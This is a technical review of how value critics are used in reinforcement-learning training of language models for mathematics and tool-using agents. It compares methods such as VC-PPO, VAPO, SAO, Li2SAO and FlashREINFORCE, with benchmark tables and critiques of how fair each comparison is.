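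### Why PPO shortened the solutions

The policy was Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that had first learned a reasoning format from a few dozen examples. It trained on past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, and some synthetic ones. The team tested it on the two most recent years of the competition. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. PPO used the customary settings for training on human preferences, with λ = 0.95 and a critic that started as a copy of a reward model, a network that scores finished responses. As soon as training began, the solutions became much shorter and accuracy fell.

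The answer checker ignored length, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages and found that they were higher for earlier tokens. A reward model is trained to score a response only at its last token, so it gives half a solution a low score for being incomplete, even if the policy is likely to finish it correctly. The score therefore rises as the solution grows, which makes the one-step differences mostly positive, and GAE adds them up. The team concluded that this favoured early tokens and therefore short responses.

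A more direct reason is that when λ is below 1, a critic that underestimates the value of unfinished states pushes the policy to end rollouts early. A critic initialised from a reward model has this bias.

The critic's training had a second fault. Its target at each token was also a blend set by λ, and the final reward had a weight of λⁿ for a token n steps before the end. At λ = 0.95, that weight is 0.6% for a token 100 steps from the end and practically zero for one 1,000 steps away. The critic therefore learned the value of early tokens almost entirely from its own estimates at later tokens, much as the one-step DQN did on the combination lock.

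### The two repairs in VC-PPO

The first fix is to train the critic before the policy. Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, had it write solutions, and trained the critic on the final outcomes at λ = 1. The second is to then train both with λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. They call the combination value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. After the critic was pretrained, the solutions no longer collapsed in length, which is good evidence that the critic's initialization had caused the collapse.

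| Method | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ settings | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

*Qwen2.5-32B with a context limit of 8,000 tokens.*

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The two were about equal on graduate-level science questions and on programming contests, which made up little of the training data. The paper describes both repairs as essential but gives no score for VC-PPO without the critic pretraining. The amount of pretraining did affect accuracy, which after 100 steps of policy training was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The team suspects that the longest pretraining run overfitted.

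The policy's λ also had a large effect. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% at a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Accuracy was lowest at λ = 1, the only one of these settings at which the critic's errors can't bias the expected update. At 0.95, most tokens in a long solution get feedback only from changes in the critic's estimate over the next few dozen tokens. The policy still improved a great deal, so those changes probably carried some useful information. The team did not check the critic against sampled continuations, so it is unknown whether this 32-billion-parameter critic was less flat than the smaller ones that others have measured.

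When λ is below 1, errors in the value estimates for later states bias the policy update, as in the collapse of ordinary PPO. Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use an arbitrary value function without additional bias, but their derivation removes only the estimate for the current state.

### VAPO and the objections to it

A fixed λ suits some solution lengths better than others. *VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, keeps λ = 1 for the critic but makes the policy's λ depend on the length l of the solution:

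λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where α is a constant that the trainer chooses. With α = 1, λ is 0.999 for a solution of 1,000 tokens and 0.9999 for one of 10,000. In both cases about 37% of the final reward's weight survives at the first token, whereas a fixed λ of 0.999 would leave almost nothing of it in the longer solution.

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, accept that VAPO improved results on hard benchmarks but doubt that it can guide individual steps. Their argument is theoretical, with no experiments. They object first that two neighbouring estimates both predict the same distant reward, so the difference between them may be tiny and noisy at the early decisions that matter most. They also object that the value of a proof can drop sharply at a single wrong step, while neural networks tend to learn smooth functions and so average over the drop.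 Adjusting λ can't help with either problem, because it only changes the weights on the differences between the critic's estimates and can't add information that those differences lack.

The second objection fits the later measurements of value flattening well. A third objection is weaker. Shao and Cheng argue that a high value doesn't indicate which token the policy should write next or why, but the policy update needs only the relative values of the possible tokens, which accurate estimates would provide. They also point out that an early contradiction can ruin a whole proof however good the later steps are. But the contradiction is part of the text so far, so the true value drops as soon as it appears. The difficulty is getting a critic to detect it.

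*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the only VAPO scores here from a team other than its developers. The team ran VAPO with α = 1 on two smaller models, and it scored about the same as GRPO on one (45.3% against 45.2%) and slightly lower on the other (47.6% against 48.3%). They used the same training settings for every method, so VAPO might have scored higher with better tuning.

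### Plain PPO with λ = 1

Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open-source project that Jingcheng Hu and colleagues published in 2025, kept PPO's critic but set λ to 1 and left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), Hu and colleagues found that this plain version of PPO is enough for stable training at scale.

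This suggests that the collapse at ByteDance came from bootstrapping from a bad critic, rather than from having a critic at all. At λ = 1 the same critic would be only a baseline, so it couldn't make stopping early look better on average. Yuan and colleagues don't report a run that kept the reward-model critic and changed λ to 1, which would have tested this directly. Stability also didn't guarantee a good score, since their run with λ = 1 throughout was stable but scored 6.4 points below GRPO.

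The best value of λ may be just below 1. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on a collection of short reasoning puzzles. They chose the second value so that 40% of the final reward's weight would remain after 8,192 tokens. The lower value clearly raised the reward that the policy earned, with two critics and two runs each. They point out that earlier comparisons, including those in Open-Reasoner-Zero and *DeepSeek-R1*, compared λ = 1 with much lower values, at which the final reward has almost no weight at the early tokens of a long response. A critic may therefore have looked useless because these comparisons missed the narrow range of λ in which it helps.

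### Two small critics in place of a large one

To save computing resources, Liu and colleagues tried critics from the same Qwen3 family as the policy but much smaller. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters could train a policy with 8 billion, though not as well as a full-size critic. Adding a second small critic and averaging their predictions hardly helped at first, because both critics had started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same rollouts, so their predictions were nearly the same.

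Their method, AsyPPO, splits the rollouts for each problem between the two critics. Each critic sees every problem but different attempts at it, and their predictions then differ enough for the average to be more useful. The spread between the two predictions serves two further purposes:

- Where the critics agree most closely, in 20% of states, AsyPPO leaves the token out of the policy update, on the theory that there is little left to learn there.
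- Where they disagree most, in another 20%, the token still counts in the update, but AsyPPO leaves it out of the *entropy bonus*, a term that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied.

After training on 5,000 problems, AsyPPO beat ordinary PPO by more than 6 points with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3 points with 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies. With the largest policy, it also beat GRPO by about 3 points. The 14-billion-parameter policy failed to train with a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic but trained successfully with two. Using more than two critics added little further improvement. AsyPPO used about 20% less memory than PPO with a full-size critic.

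These gains are hard to attribute to better value estimates. In a test that trained the 4-billion-parameter policy on each rollout four times, leaving out the tokens on which the critics agreed added about 6 points by itself, as much as the whole gain over PPO at that size. Reusing rollouts that often risks overfitting, and skipping a fifth of the tokens may simply reduce that risk. Skipping the same number of tokens based on the policy's own certainty helped less, so the critics' agreement seems to contain some information. But two critics that share a pretrained model can also share its mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish that their estimates are accurate. Liu and colleagues did not compare the critics' predictions with sampled continuations.

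One of the paper's smaller results differs from the experiments with simulated robots, where TD3 worked best with the lower of two estimates because its critics were too optimistic. In this comparison, the average worked better, which suggests that overestimation isn't the main fault of critics that predict the policy's own results without taking a maximum over actions.

### Critics that write out their reasoning first

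An ordinary critic estimates the value of an unfinished solution in a single pass. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that one pass may not be enough. A pass through a transformer has a fixed number of sequential steps, and some artificial tasks need many more to calculate the exact value. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, a fixed-depth transformer can't calculate that value in one pass if its layer width grows only polynomially with input length. Writing out intermediate reasoning gives the network more steps. The theorem is about worst cases, so it doesn't show that half-finished mathematics solutions are this hard to evaluate.

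Their experiment is more persuasive than the theorem. They froze a policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, using ten random seeds for each size. The ordinary critics were about equally inaccurate at every size, and their errors varied a lot between seeds. The other critics, which wrote a short analysis and then gave a score from 0 to 10, were more accurate at every size, and the larger ones were more accurate than the smaller ones. They searched for the best learning rate for the ordinary critics, so the comparison doesn't seem unfair to those critics.

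On problems like those in training, the reasoning critic reduced the mean squared error from 0.067 to 0.053. In terms of a typical error, that is a change from 0.26 to 0.23 in the predicted chance of success, which is modest. On AIME problems the squared error was less than half that of the ordinary critic. The critics also had to pick the best of several possible next passages, with 32 continuations per passage as the reference:

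| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 13% | 20% | 33% |

*Share of problems on which the critic gave the best passage its highest score.*

Even the better critic missed the best of eight passages two times out of three. Mathematical skill was not the limiting factor, since OpenAI's GPT-5, which was far stronger than the policy, estimated the same policy's chances with a squared error of 0.129, more than twice that of the trained critic with 8 billion parameters. True value depends on the policy, and GPT-5 had not been trained to predict this policy's failures. Without being told the policy's size and average success rate, GPT-5 had a higher error of 0.164.

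The team then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics for 200 steps with the reasoning critic, a method they call GenAC. All the critics used λ = 1, and every method sampled eight rollouts per problem. Averaged over six benchmarks, GenAC reached 51.9%. GRPO averaged 50.0% over three runs, and VC-PPO, which uses an ordinary pretrained critic, averaged 50.9%. GenAC ran only once, and the best VC-PPO run reached 51.2%, so GenAC's lead over VC-PPO is small. GenAC was 3 to 4 points ahead of VC-PPO's average on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two sets of competition problems, but level or slightly behind on three of the other four benchmarks.

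### Critics with access to answers and other attempts

A critic is used only during training, so it can receive information that the policy never gets. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a *privileged value function*. The extra information can include a reference answer, or the other rollouts for the same problem with their scores. By the baseline proof, it doesn't bias the update at λ = 1 as long as it doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to choose. A reference answer and independent rollouts meet this condition, but the rest of the current rollout and its test result don't.

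The two papers on this idea came from Mistral AI and Tencent. Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three kinds of task. The critic received the correct answer on reasoning puzzles, the solved grid on Sudoku, and the three other rollouts with their rewards on questions about the inputs and outputs of programs. In every setting, this informed critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary critic or the group average. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the ordinary critic did worse than the group average. An ordinary critic has to more or less solve the puzzle to tell whether a half-filled grid can still be completed. The informed critics also predicted returns better, and the policy gained most where prediction improved most. These scores are rewards on the training tasks rather than a separate test, so they are evidence of faster learning but not of better generalization.

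Liang and colleagues call their version πPPO. Its critic receives one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same problem, both labeled, before it evaluates the current attempt. If all the other attempts failed, it receives two failures and the correct answer. They trained two Qwen3 models for 250 steps on a public set of 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and λ = 1. Their comparison includes DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO that replaces problems on which every rollout gets the same score.

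| Method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| GRPO | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| πPPO | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| πPPO, attempts without labels | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| πPPO, attempts with the same outcome | 43.6 | 48.6 |
| πPPO, correct answer only | 45.6 | 48.5 |

*Average accuracy in percent on five sets of competition problems.*

The lower rows show that most of the gain came from the contrast between a success and a failure, and that the correct answer alone helped little. On general science and knowledge questions, πPPO and the critic-free methods scored about the same. Even with a critic of only 0.6 billion parameters, πPPO raised the smaller policy to 47.8%, above every method that lacked the extra information.

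Near the end of a solution, the squared error of πPPO's informed critic was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for PPO's critic, measured against 256 continuations per state. Given one attempt that would pass and one that would fail, the informed critic ranked the passing one higher 94% of the time at that point, compared with 78% for PPO's critic. Part of this advantage comes from having read a correct attempt, which lets the critic compare final answers. It is harder for a critic to track how the measured chance of success changes from one passage to the next. In the two most common kinds of passage, the correlation with these changes was near zero for PPO's critic and about 0.2 for πPPO's, which is still weak.

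Since λ was 1, the policies probably improved because the feedback was less noisy, not because it was better targeted at each step. A critic that correctly predicts an outcome once it is settled keeps later tokens from being rewarded or penalized for it, even if the critic doesn't identify which passage settled it.

### Blending a value model with sampled rewards

Critics are least reliable early in training, when group averages already work. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore tested a second method, TETHER, which uses a weighted mix of the two as the baseline:

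b = (1 − ρ) × average of the other rollouts + ρ × critic's estimate

The weight ρ starts at 0. After each batch, the program finds the ρ that would have best predicted that batch's rewards and uses a smoothed version of it on the next batch, so no rollout influences its own baseline. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on the puzzles and formal proofs, matched it on the program questions, and did worse on Sudoku.

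Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *$V_{0.5}$*, apply a statistical test to each problem instead. Their value model never trains alongside the policy. It predicts the success rate on a new problem from the problem's text and 256 recent examples of what the policy got right and wrong. The prediction covers only the start of a rollout, so every token shares one advantage, as in GRPO. The policy then makes four attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the program compares their average v̄ with the predicted average V. For k attempts, the method computes

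D = max(0, (v̄ − V)² − 1/k)

w = D / (D + 1/k)

and uses w v̄ + (1 − w) V as the baseline. The term 1/k is the largest variance that the average of k such rewards can have.

Suppose the model predicts an even chance, so V = 0. If three of the four attempts pass, v̄ is 0.5 and the squared gap is 0.25, exactly 1/k. The method attributes the gap to chance and keeps 0 as its baseline. If all four pass, v̄ is 1, so D = 0.75 and w = 0.75, and the baseline moves to 0.75. A gap that large also triggers more attempts, two at a time, up to 16. The test limits the damage from a bad prediction, but it is lenient, because with four attempts it rejects a prediction of 50% only if all four have the same result.

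The baseline now depends partly on the rollout's own reward, so the update is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Zhang and colleagues accept this and prove that the bias of the baseline itself is at most 1/√k. With four attempts, that bound is half the distance between the baseline for an even chance of success and the baseline for certain success. The bound is loose, and the typical bias may be much smaller.

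In training runs on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, V0.5 learned faster than GRPO and DAPO and, by the team's account, finished more than 10% ahead. Versions with a fixed four or eight attempts per problem also beat GRPO with 16, while versions with one or two failed to converge. The runs with fewer attempts per problem covered more problems per step to keep the total number of attempts equal. A run with four attempts therefore covered four times as many problems as one with 16, which could speed up learning whatever the baseline. A GRPO run with four attempts would have separated this effect from that of the baseline, but the published comparison includes GRPO only with 16.

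### Better values or more compute?

The strongest evidence that value information itself improves the policy comes from comparisons that changed only the critic's input. In πPPO, removing the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 50.3% to 44.1%, even though the critic still read the same two attempts and used nearly the same compute. In *Le Critique*, the ordinary and informed critics had identical hardware and training settings, and the informed one did better on every task. Extra compute can't explain either result, but neither shows that a critic is a better use of compute than more rollouts.

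Comparisons with GRPO are less even. By its team's estimate, GenAC used about 4.5 times as much total computation as GRPO, for a gain of about 2 points. With that much computation, GRPO could have trained for 900 steps instead of 200, or sampled 36 rollouts per problem instead of eight. By the same calculation, VinePPO, which estimates values by sampling continuations, would have used even more computation than GenAC. In *Le Critique*, runs with a critic used two more eight-GPU machines than runs without one, which doubled the hardware on the puzzles. V0.5's value model took about 40 hours to pretrain on 128 GPUs. Its training data came from earlier GRPO runs, including runs of the same model it later helped to train. A developer could reuse the value model in many training runs, but a single comparison with GRPO leaves out the pretraining computation.

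πPPO comes off best on this count. On the smaller model it generated 2.5 billion tokens, against 2.3 billion for GRPO and 4.4 billion for DAPO, which throws many rollouts away. Its critic also has to read two extra solutions for every rollout, and the token count doesn't include that work.

Some of the GRPO baselines also look weak. Yuan and colleagues measured 38.9% for GRPO on AIME, but they also cite DeepSeek's result of 47.0% from a comparable run on the same base model, only 1.8 points below VC-PPO. DeepSeek's training problems aren't public, so better data may account for some of the difference between the two GRPO results. In the V0.5 experiments, GRPO had a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, and V0.5 had none. Such a penalty can slow a policy's learning, which gives V0.5 an advantage unrelated to value estimates.

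Larger groups might not close the gap. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that doubling a group from 8 to 16 rollouts reduces the maximum standard error of its baseline from 0.19 to 0.13, and every token still gets the same baseline. But more rollouts also reduce noise in the update itself, and a longer run gives the policy more chances to learn. None of these teams gave GRPO the extra compute that their critics used.

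## Training comparisons on long tasks with tools

In each turn, an agent model writes a command or a search query, a program runs it, and the output is added to the text that the model reads next. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 300 turns per software bug, and the only reward came from the tests at the end.

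In long tasks, one score has to cover many more decisions, and a critic's estimates are least reliable for the early ones. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested PPO critics on simulated household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). As in the VinePPO test, they compared the critic's ranking of possible next actions with the results of continuations sampled after each one. The ranking got worse the further a state was from the end of the task, and it was close to chance for the most distant third of states. Part of this decline may come from the measurement, because early actions probably differ less in value and a handful of continuations can't rank them reliably either.

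Long rollouts also vary widely in length. To keep GPUs busy, a trainer can work *asynchronously*, with some GPUs generating rollouts while others update the policy. But GRPO can't use a rollout until its whole group has finished, so in a group of eight, seven quick rollouts may wait for a slow one. The policy goes through several updates during the wait, so the finished rollouts come from an increasingly outdated version of it.

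Tool output causes a different problem. Trainers leave it out of the policy update because the policy didn't choose it, but GAE normally still steps through every token. If a command returns a 5,000-token test log and λ = 0.999, a reward that comes after the log would keep less than 1% of its weight in the command's advantage estimate, and the critic's value estimates within the log would make up the rest.

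### SAO

The method that Hou and colleagues propose, single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), generates one rollout per problem and trains on it as soon as it finishes. Without a group there is no group average to use as a baseline, so SAO brings back the critic, with four changes to make it more accurate:

- The critic goes through large-scale pretraining before the policy starts to learn.
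- It gets two updates for each policy update, so that it can keep up with the changing policy.
- Its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, stay frozen, because training them produced large and unstable gradients.
- GAE skips tool output. The one-step difference at the last token of a command uses the critic's estimate at the first token that the policy writes after reading the result.

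The last change credits a command with how much its result raised or lowered the predicted chance of success. Randomness in the tool's response adds noise but no bias, because the policy chose the command before the response arrived.

SAO uses VAPO's length-dependent λ with α = 1.5, so the final reward has about half its full weight in the first token's advantage. A critic error that lasts for the whole rollout therefore biases that advantage about half as much as it would at λ = 0.

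Because some rollouts come from older versions of the policy, SAO also compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. If the ratio falls outside a set range (0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs), the token has no effect on the update. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so Hou and colleagues gave GRPO the same clipping rule for the main comparison. The policy was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which could run Python while solving the mathematics problems.

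| Benchmark | GRPO, same clipping | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 27.0 | 29.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |

*Accuracy in percent. All but the first are mathematics benchmarks.*

SAO's lead on SWE-Bench Verified is 14 of 500 problems, about one standard error of the difference between two independent scores of this size. The mathematics results are more convincing because the lead is close to 4 points on all four benchmarks. The two methods performed about equally for roughly the first 400 steps. SAO then pulled ahead, around when its critic became clearly more accurate than a critic updated only once per policy update.

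The SAO and GRPO runs differed in the number of problems per batch as well as in the critic. Each batch held 128 rollouts, which covered 128 problems for SAO but only 16 for GRPO, with eight attempts at each. The greater variety in each SAO update could help by itself, and Hou and colleagues ran no experiment that separates this effect from the critic's.

Their ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, say more about the critic:

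| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All critic layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO, without the new clipping | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| No critic, average of recent rewards as baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| Starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 |

The version without a critic also used single rollouts, and its baseline was the average of the last eight rewards on the same problem. After training, it performed about as well as the starting model. Each pass through the data includes only one attempt at each problem, so the average covers eight passes and is badly out of date while the policy is improving. SAO's critic beat this poor substitute, but a better substitute might have come closer to matching the critic.

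Hou and colleagues also tried estimating one value per turn instead of one per token. After 400 steps, two versions of this approach scored 85.8% and 87.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8% for token-level values. Both versions gave every token in a turn the same advantage, unlike SP³O, which had improved results by training its critic at only a few points in each response but kept token-level advantages. SAO was later used in training GLM-5.2, a much larger model.

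### Early updates from an untrained critic

SAO's pretrained critic isn't public, so *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese retailer JD.com, tested a reproduction without one, called LiSAO. LiSAO's critic starts as a copy of the policy with a new output layer and trains for only ten steps before the policy starts to learn. The study compared LiSAO with GRPO by training 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for 500 steps on mathematics problems, either in plain text or with a Python interpreter.

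When policy updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on plain reasoning and −5 on tool use. The variance of its errors was therefore about four times the variance of the returns on reasoning and six times on tool use, and a constant guess would have been far better. Explained variance reached zero by about step 30 on reasoning and step 36 on tool use.

At step 100, LiSAO's average score on three years of AIME problems was 9.9 points below GRPO's on reasoning and 6.0 points below on tool use. The reasoning gap was 11.1 points at step 200 and shrank to 1.7 by step 500. On tool use, LiSAO overtook GRPO and finished 1.4 points ahead, which is little more than one of the 90 problems tested.

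Bai and colleagues attribute the early gap to the untrained critic, whose noise fed directly into the advantages. The timing supports this for tool use, where LiSAO solved about 44% of its training problems at step 25 and GRPO about 55%, while explained variance was still negative. The gap closed as the critic improved. The timing fits less well on plain reasoning, where LiSAO kept pace at first and fell behind only after step 50, when explained variance was already positive. A critic that is barely better than a constant is still a worse baseline than GRPO's group average, which adjusts to the difficulty of each problem. That would explain why the gap opened late. Lasting damage from the first updates might also explain it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

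It is also hard to tell how much of the harm came from noise and how much from bias. LiSAO uses the same λ as SAO, so lasting errors can bias its updates. Bai and colleagues also point out that the length of a rollout depends on actions the policy has not yet taken, so if the training code sets λ by the length or divides the update by it, the usual proof that baseline errors cancel no longer applies automatically.

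*EVPO* (2026) isolates the critic's role more cleanly, though on small puzzle games. It describes two changes to PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FrozenLake. One replaced the critic's estimates with the batch's average return for the first 50 or 25 steps, while the critic kept learning. The other trained the critic alone for 200 steps before policy training started. Both improved on ordinary PPO with the same random seed and otherwise identical settings, which is good evidence that the critic's early estimates harmed the policy.

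The problem can be much worse with a larger critic on terminal tasks, where an agent types commands into a computer. In *T1* (2026), an untrained critic's explained variance started at −33.6 and stayed below zero for 30 of 58 logged steps. A pretrained critic's explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86, but that run also used a denser reward, which may be easier to predict.

However, explained variance can be high even when the policy performs badly. In one PPO variant in *EasyPPO* (2026), it came close to 1 only after the policy had collapsed, presumably because a collapsed policy's results are easy to predict.

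### Deciding when to rely on the critic

As a remedy, Bai and colleagues propose Li²SAO, which starts with group comparison and switches to the critic later. At first, the policy makes eight attempts at each problem and learns from group-relative advantages, as in GRPO. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict each attempt's reward minus the group average. With this target, the critic can't reduce its loss just by recognizing easy problems. A second loss term trains it to rate successful finished attempts above failed ones.

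Training switches permanently to single rollouts and the critic's advantages after at least 60 steps, once the critic has met two conditions for ten steps in a row: its explained variance for the group-relative rewards exceeds 0.2, and it correctly orders more than 65% of success–failure pairs. If the switch hasn't happened by step 150, it happens then anyway. In the mathematics runs, it came at step 142 for reasoning and step 137 for tool use.

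Both tests use only the critic's estimate at the last token of each attempt. A critic could therefore pass them by detecting wrong final answers, even if it can't evaluate the steps that led to those answers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't guarantee accurate value estimates.

| Task and step | GRPO | LiSAO | Li²SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, step 100 | 35.1 | 25.2 | 42.5 |
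| Reasoning, step 500 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| Tool use, step 100 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 52.2 |
| Tool use, step 500 | 61.8 | 63.2 | 64.6 |

*Average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026.*

Li²SAO did best throughout, but the critic can't explain all of its lead over GRPO. Li²SAO was already 7.4 points ahead on reasoning at step 100, before the critic had influenced the policy. That early lead must come from clipping or chance, since Li²SAO used SAO's clipping rule and GRPO used a narrower range. LiSAO is a better comparison because it used the same clipping rule as Li²SAO. The delayed switch raised Li²SAO's reasoning score above LiSAO's by 17.3 points at step 100 and 5.1 at step 500.

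On SWE-bench Verified, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 24.6% of problems when trained with GRPO, 25.4% with LiSAO and 27.2% with Li²SAO. A version of the model specialized in code solved 52.8%, 53.2% and 54.2%, respectively. LiSAO's lead over GRPO was four problems with the first model and two with the second, so a critic without pretraining roughly matched group comparison on long coding tasks.

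Single rollouts also saved time. With the GPUs split evenly between generation and training, 500 training steps on reasoning tasks took 51.5 hours with GRPO and 31.8 with LiSAO. The gap was smaller when Bai and colleagues assigned three quarters of the GPUs to generation for GRPO, which cut its time to 36.4 hours. On tool use, with the faster split for each method, GRPO took 39.6 hours and LiSAO took 35.5. The critic takes up memory, which *SAPO* (2026) avoids by having one model produce both the actions and the value estimates.

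SCALE, the method in *From Outcomes to Steps*, continuously adjusts how much it relies on the critic. Its critic predicts both the return and the chance of success. SCALE computes an advantage from each prediction, multiplies the success advantage by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the return advantage. The weight is the product of two scores, one for how much the success prediction reduces squared error compared with a constant guess and one for its explained variance. If half the rollouts succeed, always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A critic with a mean squared error of 0.20 and errors that average to zero scores 0.2 on both measures, so its weight is only 0.04.

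Liu and colleagues compared versions of the method on function calling (BFCL-v4) and on tasks across simulated apps (AppWorld), with an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Method | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| GRPO | 37.8 | 31.7 |
| SCALE | 51.8 | 49.1 |
| SCALE, reliability weight removed | 48.0 | 45.8 |
| SCALE, success advantage removed | 46.3 | 44.0 |
| SCALE, success advantage from one-step differences only | 39.8 | 31.1 |
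| SCALE, success prediction removed | 43.3 | 39.9 |

*Average success in percent over four attempts per task.*

Using only one-step differences in predicted success worked worse than omitting the success advantage, while summing the differences over many steps helped. This is expected from the mathematics of bootstrapping when a critic's estimates for single actions are often wrong. However, SCALE without its success prediction should be close to ordinary PPO, and it still scored 7 and 13 points higher than PPO. Something else in the implementation evidently accounts for a good part of the improvement.

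### Single rollouts without a critic

If the critic is this hard to train, one alternative is to drop it and keep SAO's single rollouts. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a report from NVIDIA, does this and uses the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. This baseline is crude because it ignores how hard each problem is. If the policy solves half the problems in a batch 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the baseline is 0.5. A success on an easy problem then gets an advantage of +0.5, whereas a baseline for that problem would give +0.05. The update is still right on average, apart from a small rescaling, but it is noisier.

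Two further rules keep training stable. The first gives every rollout the same total weight, regardless of length. If every token counted equally, a failure of 4,000 tokens would have four times the influence of a success of 1,000. When Hu and colleagues switched a running experiment to equal weight per token, the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% within about 150 updates. The second rule discards a whole rollout if the policy's probabilities for its tokens have changed too much, on average, since the rollout was generated.

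On mathematics with a Python tool, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.0% when trained with FlashREINFORCE and 30.3% when trained with GRPO. The GRPO-trained model stopped calling the tool within about 200 steps. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 67.1% with FlashREINFORCE and 60.3% with GRPO, even though FlashREINFORCE used rollouts about eight updates old and GRPO used ones about one update old.

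These gains may have little to do with single rollouts. In a more controlled test, Hu and colleagues gave both approaches the same loss and the same filter for outdated rollouts. One approach used a single attempt at each of 128 problems per update, and the other used four attempts at each of 32 problems, with the group average as the baseline. Over nearly 4,000 updates, their average accuracies differed by less than half a point. The test used a small model on mathematics without tools, so the result may not hold for agents. SAO may also still have gained from having more problems in each batch, because in this test any such benefit could have been offset by the single-rollout approach's cruder baseline.

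FlashREINFORCE shows that single rollouts can work without a critic, although SAO's version with recent rewards failed. It ran for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without collapsing. On ALFWorld, with a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 98.3% in familiar settings and 96.5% in new ones. SCALE reached 97.4% from the same starting model, so methods with and without a critic have both nearly solved this benchmark.

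There is no direct comparison between FlashREINFORCE and SAO. Hu and colleagues present their method as a way to save computation, but concede that a learned value model can assign credit more precisely across the turns of a long task.

### Using a model's judgement to decide where to measure

Sampling continuations gives reliable value estimates, but doing it at every step of a long task takes a lot of compute. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents ProVer, a method that uses less compute by measuring values in only one place per group. ProVer starts with ordinary GRPO groups of eight attempts. In each group with some successes but fewer than half, a separate language model compares one successful attempt with the failures and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.

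ProVer scores the chosen turns by running new continuations rather than by using the judge's opinion. It restores the task to its state just before those turns and runs eight continuations with the current policy, then does the same from the state just after them. If two of eight succeed from the first state and six of eight from the second, the estimated advantage of those turns is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50. ProVer adds this estimate to the GRPO advantage of every token in those turns, but leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged if the estimate is zero or negative.

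A bad choice by the judge therefore mostly wastes continuations. It can still cause some error, because eight continuations are few and ProVer keeps only the positive estimates. If the chosen turns leave the chance of success unchanged at 50%, the estimate will still be positive about 40% of the time, and the average bonus, counting the zeros, will be about 0.10. This is small compared with the GRPO advantage of a success in such a group, which is more than 0.5.

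Jung and colleagues trained models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task:

| Method | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as ProVer | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| CriticSearch, which uses a model's scores directly | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

*Average score in percent on the three tasks.*

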